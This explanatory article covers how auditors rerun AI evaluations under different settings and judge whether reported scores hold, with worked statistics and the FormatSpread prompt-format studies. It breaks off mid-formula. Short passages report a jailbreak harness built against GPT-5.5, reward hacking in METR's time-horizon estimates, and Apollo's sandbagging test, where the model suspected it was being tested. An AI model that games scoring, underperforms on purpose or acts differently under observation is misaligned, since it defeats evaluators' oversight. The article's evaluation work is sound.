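# Auditing reported AI results by rerunning evaluations under different settings

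## What a reported AI score is made of

A reported AI score is the output of a computer program that sends a set of questions or tasks to a model, collects the answers, grades each one and combines the grades into a number. Developers publish these scores when they release a model and use them to support claims, such as that it writes better code than the previous model or refuses dangerous requests more often than a competitor's.

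Because the test is a program, people outside the company can often rerun it with different settings and see whether the claim still holds. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and kept a public ranking of them, looked into conflicting scores on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Its article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three versions of the test code on the same models. Analytics India Magazine reported that one of them, Meta's LLaMA 65B, scored 0.488 with one version and 0.637 with another. The model and the questions were the same, so the difference of about 15 points came from the test code. The order of the models also changed depending on the version used.

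### One question, start to finish

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a free framework for writing evaluations, a test has three components: a dataset of items with their target answers, a solver that gets a response out of the model, and a scorer. An invented item shows what goes on inside them. The item is a question, four options and a target answer, B. Before the model sees it, the program inserts it into a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout that every item shares:

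```
The following is a multiple-choice question about science.

Question: Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?
A. Oxygen
B. Nitrogen
C. Argon
D. Carbon dioxide
Answer:
```

Another template might use "(A)" instead of "A.", drop the first line, or ask for an explanation before the letter. Many templates also put a few solved questions before the real one. This is called few-shot prompting, or "five-shot" when there are five solved questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the practice to early language models, which could only continue a text and needed examples to show what kind of continuation the tester wanted. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gave every model the same five examples in each subject.

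The program then calls the model, either on the tester's own machines or over the internet through a company's programming interface (API). *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments, warns that two companies may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. For example, one may accept shorter inputs or store the model's numbers at lower precision to save money.

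After the model responds, a program has to find the answer in the text, a step called answer extraction. Suppose the model writes "A common guess is oxygen, but the answer is B." A person would read the answer as B. A program that takes the first capital letter standing on its own extracts A and marks the model wrong. One that looks for a letter after the words "answer is" extracts B, and one that accepts only one-letter replies finds no answer. Readers can't tell from the final score alone which of these programs was used.

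The scoring rule turns the extracted answer into a grade, here 1 for a match with the target and 0 otherwise. It must also specify how to grade a blank or a refusal. A refusal is probably wrong in a science quiz, but it may be the right answer in a test of whether a model helps with dangerous requests.

The last component is the metric, the formula that combines the grades. If the model gets 180 of 300 biology questions and 90 of 100 physics questions right, its score is 67.5% when averaged over questions and 75% when averaged over subjects. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that this choice moves MMLU scores by several percentage points, and that published results often omit it.

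When the program tries each item several times, the score also depends on how the metric combines the attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all of them do. A model that succeeds 75% of the time on each independent attempt has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. Pass@k suits a tool whose user can discard failures, but pass^k is often more relevant to a safety claim, since a safeguard that works on only one attempt in three offers little protection.

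### Temperature, top-p and seeds

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The probability of token $i$ is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$, where $z_i$ is the token's score and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose that after "Answer:" the letters A, B, C and D have scores of 2, 3, 0 and 1, and every other token is too unlikely to matter.

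| Temperature | A | B (correct) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.7% | 86.5% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 23.7% | 64.4% | 3.2% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 27.6% | 45.5% | 10.2% | 16.7% |

Raising the temperature spreads probability from the most probable token to the others, and lowering it does the reverse. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$, so by convention "temperature zero" means greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. With greedy decoding, the model in the table answers correctly every time, but at temperature 2 the same model is wrong more often than right.

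A second decoding parameter, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.8, B and A have a combined probability of 88.1%, so C and D are dropped and the chance of B rises to 73.1%.

Computers make these random draws with a number generator, and the seed is the number that starts it off. The same seed gives the same draws. Testers also use seeds for other random choices. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) drew its few-shot examples with a fixed seed so that every model saw the same ones. Neither a fixed seed nor temperature zero makes a run perfectly repeatable. The International Network points out that outputs still vary for reasons unrelated to sampling, such as how a provider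 batches customers' requests.

Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the tester can set how much. More reasoning generally raises scores and always costs more to run. Output length is usually capped, and a model that reaches the cap before stating its answer has given none.

### Grading without any writing

Multiple-choice items can be scored using the probability that the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt. The software counts the most probable option as the model's answer, so it doesn't need to sample a written response or extract an answer from one.

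What exactly counts as "the option" is a further choice. For *PalmX 2025* (2025), a test of knowledge about Arabic and Islamic culture, the organisers scored only the labels A to D, so that the length of an answer could not affect the result. The alternative is to score the full text of each option. An option $y$ with $\ell$ tokens, following a prompt $x$, then gets the log-likelihood

$$\mathcal{L}(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

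The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so extra tokens tend to lower an option's total, which puts long options at a disadvantage. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a collection of higher-mathematics questions, corrects for this by adjusting each score for length. The usual adjustment is to divide by the number of tokens. In the invented item, suppose "Nitrogen" is one token with a log-probability of −1.2, "Carbon dioxide" is two tokens with −1.5 and −0.1, and the other two options score far lower. Nitrogen wins on the plain sum, −1.2 against −1.6, but carbon dioxide wins on the average per token, −0.8 against −1.2, so whether the model is marked correct depends on the scoring rule.

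Differences of this kind do not average out over a whole test. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used program for running such tests, compared two common styles on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. One style scores the text of each answer without listing the options first, and the other lists the options and scores the letter. Mistral-7B got 50.1% in the first style and 72.4% in the second. GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, and Llama-2-7B's score hardly changed. So no fixed correction can convert one style's scores into the other's. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the sizes of the gaps may well be different now, but evaluators still have to choose between the styles.

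According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparing probabilities is more common for models that have only finished the first stage of training and have not yet learned a question-and-answer format, while grading the written answer is standard for finished models. Many APIs do not reveal the probabilities, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* compares probabilities for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and grades written answers for closed ones. This is reasonable, but any gap in scores between the two groups is then partly due to the different scoring rules.

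### Judges and harnesses

Multiple-choice questions do not cover most of what people want to know about a model. If the answer is an essay or a conversation, a program cannot simply match it against a target, because the same idea can be worded in many ways. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. It is complicated by the fact that the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the language models under test.

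Testers use judge models, which are language models that grade another model's output, usually against a written rubric. Anthropic rates such graders as flexible and able to catch nuance, but they cost more than ordinary code and can grade the same output differently a second time. Both Anthropic and the International Network advise checking them against human graders. Ordinary code gives credit only for the kinds of success its writer thought of. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task, as written, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result.

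The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software around the model during a test: the prompts, any tools and memory, the retries, and the loop that decides when to call the model again. A single multiple-choice question needs almost no harness. For an agent, a model that works through a long task by using tools, the harness is a large part of what the test measures. Anthropic says that to evaluate an agent is to evaluate "the harness and the model working together." The introductory example in *Inspect* tests whether a model can tell what a person in a story falsely believes. Its solver asks the model to reason step by step, takes its answer, and then has it criticise and revise that answer. Removing the criticism and revision may well change the score, even though the questions and grading stay the same.

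A configuration is one complete choice of prompt template, decoding parameters, scoring rule, harness, and budget of attempts, tokens or time. Every reported score comes from at least one configuration.

### Who the auditors are

A third-party auditor is a person or organisation that checks a claim about a model built by someone else. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that when a product team examines its own system, the work should be called "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than "audit".

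*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small field. It includes nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies what AI agents can do on their own, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and Irregular, a commercial firm, specialises in security. Governments run their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), CAISI covers general abilities like mathematics and software engineering, and dangerous ones in the cyber, chemical and biological domains. Academics also do a good deal of this work, often with no more access than a paying customer.

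Some evaluators are more independent than others. Brundage and colleagues point out that many rely on a developer's goodwill for early or deeper access, and some for funding.

### Rerunning, reading and inventing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body of the large AI developers, distinguishes several ways an outsider can assess a developer's safety test. A methodology review examines the design on paper. It can show that a quiz about germs measures general biology more than the ability to build a weapon, but it cannot catch a mistake that appears only when the code runs. Replication means running the developer's own test again, which the Forum says often reveals errors in the original code, hidden bias in the scoring, or surprising sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. An assessor can also use an entirely different method, which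 may reveal dangers the developer never looked for. But if the new test disagrees with the old one, it can be hard to tell why, because the whole method changed at once.

Rerunning a test under different settings sits between replication and a new method. The auditor keeps the items and changes the configuration, ideally one setting at a time, so that a change in the score has a traceable cause. (Which changes are fair, and how large a difference must be before it means anything, are questions of procedure and statistics.)

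To rerun an evaluation under different settings, an auditor needs it as runnable code that can be altered, with its items and grading rules. The UK AI Security Institute offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations for *Inspect*, and a user can run one on a different model by changing a single argument in the command. Repeating an earlier result also requires details of how it was produced. The International Network tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact code version and every setting, and to keep full logs of inputs and outputs. Published reports often omit some of these details. Biderman and colleagues could find no technical report stating which prompt style the makers of Mistral-7B had used, so they had to infer the probable one from the scores.

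Products have configurations as well, and companies change them without changing the model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and list system prompts, filters, tools and memory among the things that can change after an audit. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), an outside audit of ChatGPT, found that results on tests of social bias and safety differed depending on how the researchers accessed the system and on its web-search setting. So when a developer reports that model A is safer than model B, the claim rests on two scores produced under settings that somebody chose, and it may not hold under other settings.

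## How an auditor reruns a test and decides whether a claim holds

An auditor who wants to check a reported score works in roughly this order:

1. State the claim that the score supports.
2. Reproduce the reported number under the original settings.
3. Fix the configuration set, the list of configurations to try, before seeing results from any of them.
4. Run one configuration several times to measure the noise floor, the spread that appears when no setting has changed.
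5. Change one setting at a time, then try combinations.
6. Read transcripts to find out why the scores moved.
7. Report every result.

The list combines advice from people who evaluate AI models with a method that psychologists and statisticians developed for checking published findings.

### The claim decides the settings

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim, and each calls for different settings.

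A capability claim is a claim that a system can do some kind of task when the setup draws out its best performance. To test one, the auditor should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have, because a model that fails in a poor setup may succeed in a better one. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in a test of attacks on simulated networks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI advises calling such a score a lower bound.

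A comparison claim is a claim that one system outperforms another under equivalent conditions. To test it, the auditor keeps the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both systems, and uses either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand. For example, METR reran models after it added tasks and moved to new testing software, so that differences in scores would reflect the models and not the changes to the test.

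To test a claim that a system's safeguards withstand a certain kind of attacker, the auditor needs the strongest attack that attacker could credibly mount, because a test with weaker attacks supports only a claim about those attacks. In the UK institute's test of GPT-5.5, experts found a jailbreak, a prompt pattern that gets past a model's safeguards. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the pattern in place across turns and applied it to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied.

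The kind of claim also determines what counts against it. Suppose one of ten prompt templates gives a much higher success rate than the others. If the claim is that the model can do a task, that template is the best evidence for it, provided the model didn't cheat. If the claim is that model A beats model B, the auditor has to check whether the ranking depends on the template. If the claim is that a model's safeguards are robust, and "success" means getting dangerous instructions out of it, one such template refutes the claim.

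OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test claims about what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users. These claims often matter most for safety, and there is less agreement about the right settings for testing them.

### Reproducing the reported number

Before changing any settings, the auditor runs the developer's own configuration. The International Network recommends starting with small trial runs, comparing the results with published scores, and investigating any large discrepancy. A discrepancy may arise, for instance, because the hosting company is serving a lower-precision copy of the model or because the software is formatting conversations incorrectly. An auditor who skips this step can mistake such a fault for a property of the model.

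Sometimes an auditor can't reproduce the number because the developer did not publish all the settings. That is worth reporting, but it doesn't show that the number was wrong.

### Choosing the configurations in advance

The method for the next step comes from psychology, where researchers also make many small choices between collecting data and reporting a result. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen and colleagues (2016) proposed a "multiverse analysis", which repeats the analysis under every reasonable combination of those choices.

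Their example was a published finding that fertility during the menstrual cycle affects women's religiosity, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. They identified five arbitrary choices in the analysis, such as which days count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating" counts as single. After they removed inconsistent combinations of these choices, 120 remained for the first of the two original studies. The published result was significant (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a significant result, close to the 5% expected by chance alone. In the second study, 88 of 210 combinations gave a significant result, and much of the variation came from how the researchers had classified relationships. So rerunning an analysis this way can also show which choice a result depends on.

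In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a closely related method. It includes a specification, meaning one complete way of analysing the data, if it is consistent with the theory, statistically valid and not redundant. These rules also work well for AI tests. For example, a token limit that cuts off most answers is not a valid way to measure knowledge, and temperatures of 0.70 and 0.71 are redundant.

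People can still disagree about what is reasonable. Steegen and colleagues concede that the choice is subjective, but think that presenting a single combination is much more misleading. Simonsohn and colleagues add that the method can show whether a dispute matters. They reanalysed a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, which four published critiques had challenged with different analyses. Even if one accepted the original authors' views on the disputed points, almost any other arbitrary change made the effect statistically insignificant. Only 37 of 1,728 reasonable specifications supported the finding, so readers could see that it was fragile without settling the dispute.

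The auditor should fix the set of settings in advance because auditors can be selective too. Someone who hopes to overturn a claim could try templates until one reverses it. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI agents to recheck 324 finance papers under strict rules against this. The agents first reproduced a paper's main estimate. One agent then fixed the grid of alternative analyses before any agent ran them, and the agents that rebuilt the data were not allowed to look at the relationship under study. The final report gave the number of alternatives whose results had the same direction as the paper's claim.

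Preregistration, which means recording the plan before collecting results, helps with this, and the International Network considers it best practice. But a preregistered plan with a single configuration doesn't show what results other configurations would give. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest preregistering the whole set of configurations.

If the claim requires the best prompt, the auditor has to search for it, and should do so on different items from those used for the final score. Otherwise the winning prompt may win only because it happens to suit those items. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement, plus a handful for initial exploration. Splitting the items makes the final score less precise. A 500-item test might have only 125 items left for the final score, which doubles the standard error.

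### Is a four-point lead real?

Suppose a developer reports that model A scores 82% and model B 78% on the same 500 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of similar ones. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the score on that whole population. For a proportion $\hat p$ of $n$ independent items it is

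$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

This gives 1.7 points for A and 1.9 for B. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here is from about −1 to +9 points. It includes zero, so the lead is not statistically significant.

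But A and B answered the same questions, and some questions are hard for both. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference on each question. Suppose the detailed results are:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 360 | 50 |
| **A wrong** | 30 | 60 |

The lead comes entirely from the 80 questions on which the models differ. If A alone is right on $b$ questions and B alone on $c$, the paired standard error is approximately

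$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b = 50$ and $c = 30$, the standard error is 1.8 points. The interval now runs from about 0.5 to 7.5 points, so the lead is significant. With $b = 80$ and $c = 60$, neither overall score would change, but the standard error would be 2.4 points and the lead would not be significant. An auditor therefore needs the result for each question, which developers' reports seldom include.

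The formulas assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for these clusters roughly tripled the standard error on DROP. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40–60% too small.

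An auditor can also calculate in advance how large a lead the test could detect. Given the pattern of answers in the table, one run of 500 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 5 points, but misses a true lead of 4 points about two times in five. So a statistically insignificant difference does not show that two models are equally good. To support a claim that they are, the auditor chooses beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, say 2 points, and checks that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between -2 and +2 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests of this kind.

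### Measuring the noise floor

The same paper also compares two samples from a single model, where the true difference is zero. If the method finds a difference, the method is flawed.

Suppose the auditor runs the developer's configuration on the invented models with five seeds and finds that A leads by 4.0, 2.6, 5.2, 3.4 and 4.8 points. The average lead is 4.0 points, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. If the auditor then changes the template and a single run shows a lead of 3 points, the template may have had no effect, because variation between seeds could explain the difference. Averaging five runs reduces this noise from about 1 point to about 0.5 points.

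More runs do not make up for a shortage of questions. If the auditor asks each question $K$ times and averages the grades, Miller's formula for the variance of the score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n},$$

where $x$ is the model's average grade on a question and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its grades when it answers question $i$ repeatedly. Only the second term shrinks as $K$ grows. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, four answers per question halve the variance, but no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds of it.

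The claim determines which of these errors matters. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most claims people care about concern generalized accuracy.

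Lowering the temperature also makes scores steadier, but Miller advises against doing it for that reason because it can change the quantity being measured. In a true/false test where a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one-third and 1 across the questions, its expected score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets a question right if its chance was above one-half and wrong otherwise, which raises the score to 75%.

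### Twelve configurations

Suppose the auditor chooses three prompt templates, two temperatures, and two answer formats (answering with a letter at once or reasoning first). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 configurations. The table gives A's lead over B in points, averaged over five seeds.

| Template | Letter only, temp. 0.6 | Letter only, temp. 1 | Reasoning, temp. 0.6 | Reasoning, temp. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
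| 1 (the developer's) | +4.0 | +3.6 | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| 2 | +3.0 | +2.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| 3 | +2.0 | +1.4 | −1.2 | −2.0 |

The developer's configuration is in the top left corner of the table. Changing one setting at a time from there gives four more configurations, and A leads in all of them. This shows what each setting does by itself, but it misses every reversal, because A trails only when the models reason first under a template other than the developer's.

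The full grid takes 500 × 12 × 5 = 30,000 calls per model, compared with 12,500 for the five configurations that differ in at most one setting. The auditor can try another scoring rule without calling the tested models again, by regrading the saved answers. If a grid is too large to run in full, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend running a random sample of it.

A leads in nine configurations and trails in three. Five-run averages have a noise floor of about 0.5 points, so the differences of +0.6 and −0.4 are effectively ties. On these 500 questions, A is clearly ahead in eight configurations and clearly behind in two. For a claim about similar questions in general, the standard error is about 1.5 points if the pattern of disagreement is the same in every configuration. With that standard error, only the three largest leads are significant, one of them barely, and neither deficit is.

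Even those three are doubtful, because the auditor has made 12 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, 12 independent tests of equally good models would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{12}$). The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.4% here. A lead would have to exceed about 4.3 points to pass, and none does. The less strict Holm correction applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value and relaxes it for each one after that, but it stops at the first failure, so nothing passes here either.

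The same problem arises when an auditor compares several models. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs. Uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time, and the Bonferroni correction lowered this to 4%. He also compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three did afterwards. One of those three was not significant under another defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033.

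Correction for multiple comparisons matters most when someone searches a grid of configurations and reports the best result. An auditor who accepts a claim only if every configuration separately supports it does not need this correction, because that standard is already strict.

An auditor can also test all the results together. For the hurricanes, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms, which removed any real link between names and deaths, and reran all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data. Repeating this many times shows what the full set of results looks like when there is no effect. To compare two models this way, an auditor can toss a coin for each question and, on heads, swap A's and B's results on that question in all 12 configurations. Thousands of repetitions show how often A leads in nine or more configurations by luck. The swaps are made in all 12 together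 because the configurations use the same questions and so aren't independent.

The auditor has to judge how much each configuration should count, because statistics can't determine this. If customers nearly always let these models reason before answering, the right half of the table matters more than the left. In that half, A leads clearly in two configurations, trails clearly in two and roughly ties in two. The auditor could reasonably conclude that A does better when both models answer with a letter, but that the developer's general claim is broader than the evidence supports.

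### What the metric alone can do

The choice of metric can change a result just as much without changing a single answer. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its pass@k is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A safeguard that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. The same safeguard can therefore be accurately described as blocking 99% of attacks and as one that will probably fail against someone who tries 100 times.

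Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. A model might average 30% because it always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, in which case allowing ten attempts per task would still give 30%. Auditors can check this by looking at repeated attempts on each task.

An auditor should choose a metric that fits the claim. The International Network recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of each success. If attempts are independent, this is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate $p$. At $2 an attempt, a 1% success rate means about $200 per success, which many attackers could afford.

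A perfect record also leaves some uncertainty. If a safeguard blocks all 300 attacks in a test, the standard error formula gives zero, but a safeguard with a true failure rate of 1% would also block all 300 about 5% of the time.

### Reading the transcripts

Statistics can show that a score changed by more than chance would explain, but the auditor usually has to read the models' outputs to find out why. In the invented example, B might do better under template 3 because A reasons at greater length there and often reaches the token limit before answering. The auditor should then raise the limit for both models, rerun the test, and report both sets of results with the reason for raising the limit.

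OpenAI lists several faults to look for. A model may refuse the task or have seen the answers during training, and the task may have a missing file or a wrong answer key. The model may also exploit a loophole in the scoring (reward hacking). METR estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. After reviewers disqualified the successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

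Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly, is harder to find. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a test that made clear that high scores might lead to the removal of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. It might therefore behave differently when it does not suspect a test.

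An auditor cannot read 60,000 answers, so the International Network suggests searching for refusal phrases and using language models to scan for suspicious behaviour, then checking a sample of the resulting labels against human judgement.

### Reporting the whole distribution

Simonsohn and colleagues' specification curve is a chart with two panels. The upper panel plots the estimate from every specification, sorted from lowest to highest. The lower panel has a row for each choice, with a mark under every estimate that used it. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) uses this layout to show 4,392 AI-agent analyses of one question about immigration and support for welfare.

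For models A and B, the upper panel would have 12 points rising from −2.0 to +4.0. The three lowest would all have marks in the "reasoning" row and none in the row for template 1, so readers could see where the claim fails, which a range or an average would not show. Along with the chart, the auditor should publish the per-question results, the noise floor, the budget, and any configurations that crashed or that the auditor excluded.

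### Software and official guidance

An auditor can do much of this work with three free programs. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness stores each task's settings in a text file with a version number. It records those versions in its results file, along with the code commit (an identifier for the exact state of the software), and can also save the model's answer to every item. Stanford's HELM saves each run's specification, the requests and responses, and the statistics for each item. Inspect logs full transcripts, the settings, the code commit and the versions of installed packages, and can rescore a saved log without calling the tested model again. The auditor pins a version by installing a particular release or commit and recording it. Since packages can give different results, an auditor should begin with the one the developer used.

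Even if an auditor keeps every setting the same, a company that serves a model over the internet can change the model itself. Auditors should request a dated version where one exists, and repeat the original configuration at the end of the audit to see whether anything has changed.

The programs' statistical features are less complete. Miller confirms that Inspect's built-in standard error is correct for independent questions. But *evalci* (2026), which describes a library for comparing evaluation results, notes that existing statistics packages do not read the output of lm-evaluation-harness or HELM directly. An auditor may have to write code to turn a log into a paired comparison.

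In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft guide to automated tests of language models, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's guidance builds on that draft. It calls for the same scoring criteria and graders for every model in a comparison, but allows different prompts when the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

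The guidance excludes agents, safeguard tests and tests of how models tend to behave, and it leaves open what an evaluator with little money should do first. France's AI evaluation institute has proposed that such evaluators work out which results would change the decision at hand and start with light tests to see whether there is anything to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For an auditor who can't afford 30,000 calls per model, that probably means testing fewer configurations and choosing ones where a reversal would matter to the people relying on the claim.

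## Prompt formatting: the FormatSpread experiments and later tests

The prompt template is one of the easiest settings for an auditor to change. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much scores depend on layout details that few readers would notice, such as a colon or a capital letter. Their tool, FormatSpread, estimates a model's best and worst accuracy over many layouts of the same test.

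### Which formats count as equivalent

A test of layout must not change what the prompt means. Sclar and colleagues therefore wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates formats. In this grammar a prompt consists of fields, and each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The rules can change:

- the separator between a descriptor and its text (a colon, a dash, a line break)
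- the spacing or punctuation between fields
- the capitals in a descriptor ("passage", "Passage", "PASSAGE")
- the numbering of options (A and B, 1 and 2, I and II)
- the marks around an option label ("(A)", "[A]", "A.")

The descriptors stay the same, so "Passage" cannot become "Text". Two formats are equivalent if they have the same descriptors and the same arrangement of fields. When the option labels change from letters to numerals, any mention of them in the instructions changes too. Other rules exclude awkward layouts, such as a line break inside each field but none between fields.

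The authors took most of the permitted values from prompts that people had written, but they concede that some, such as a double colon, are unusual. An auditor could reasonably leave the unusual ones out of the configuration set.

### Searching hundreds of formats on a budget

The spread is the gap between the best and worst accuracy. If $a_i$ is the accuracy with format $i$,

$$\text{spread} = \max_i a_i - \min_i a_i.$$

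Measuring this exactly for 320 formats and 2,500 items would take 800,000 calls to the model. With 5% of that budget, an even split would give each format 125 items, and most of the calls would go to formats that are neither best nor worst. FormatSpread instead treats the search as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of many slot machines to play without knowing their payouts. Each format is a machine and each correct answer is a payout. The search, a method known as Thompson sampling, works as follows:

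1. Give every format the same starting estimate, a Beta distribution. This is a probability curve over accuracies from 0 to 1, with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the task's original format has accuracy $x$, the tool sets $\beta = 5$ and $\alpha = 5x/(1-x)$, which makes the average of the curve equal to $x$. (It never sets $\alpha$ below 1.1.)
2. Draw one random accuracy from each format's curve.
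3. Take the format with the highest draw and test it on a small batch of new items, for example 20.
4. Add the number of correct answers to that format's $\alpha$ and the number of wrong answers to its $\beta$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until half the budget is gone.
6. Use the other half to look for the worst format, starting from the updated curves and taking the lowest draw each time.

Suppose the original format has an accuracy of 60%, so that every format starts with $\alpha = 7.5$ and $\beta = 5$. With one format, the model gets 16 of the first 20 items right, which raises that format's average to 72%. With another, it gets 8 right, and the average falls to 48%. The first format will then win more of the draws and receive more tests, but the second will still win occasionally. Twenty items leave a lot of uncertainty, so one unlucky batch does not eliminate a good format.

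With 51,200 evaluations, FormatSpread came within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the evaluations were split evenly across formats. It needs only the model's answers, not its weights, so it also works through an API. A search of 320 formats on GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average.

Sclar and colleagues found that a simpler search, which starts from one format and keeps any small change that helps, was unlikely to work. When they made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in only about a third of cases, which is what chance would produce.

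### Large effects that differ between models

The main experiment used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. Of these, 19 were multiple-choice and 34 were other classification tasks. The models were LLaMA-2 in three sizes, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5. With 10 random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest reported difference was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted with larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions).

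Searching more formats finds more extreme ones. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17 points and a maximum of 88. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6 and a maximum of 56, although it required a different scoring rule.

It might seem that a comparison is still fair as long as both models get the same format. That is true only if a format helps or hurts both models equally. Write the score of model $M$ with format $p$ as $s_{M,p} = a_M + e_{M,p}$, where $a_M$ is the model's average over formats and $e_{M,p}$ is the effect of this format on this model. The difference between two models is then

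$$s_{A,p} - s_{B,p} = (a_A - a_B) + (e_{A,p} - e_{B,p}).$$

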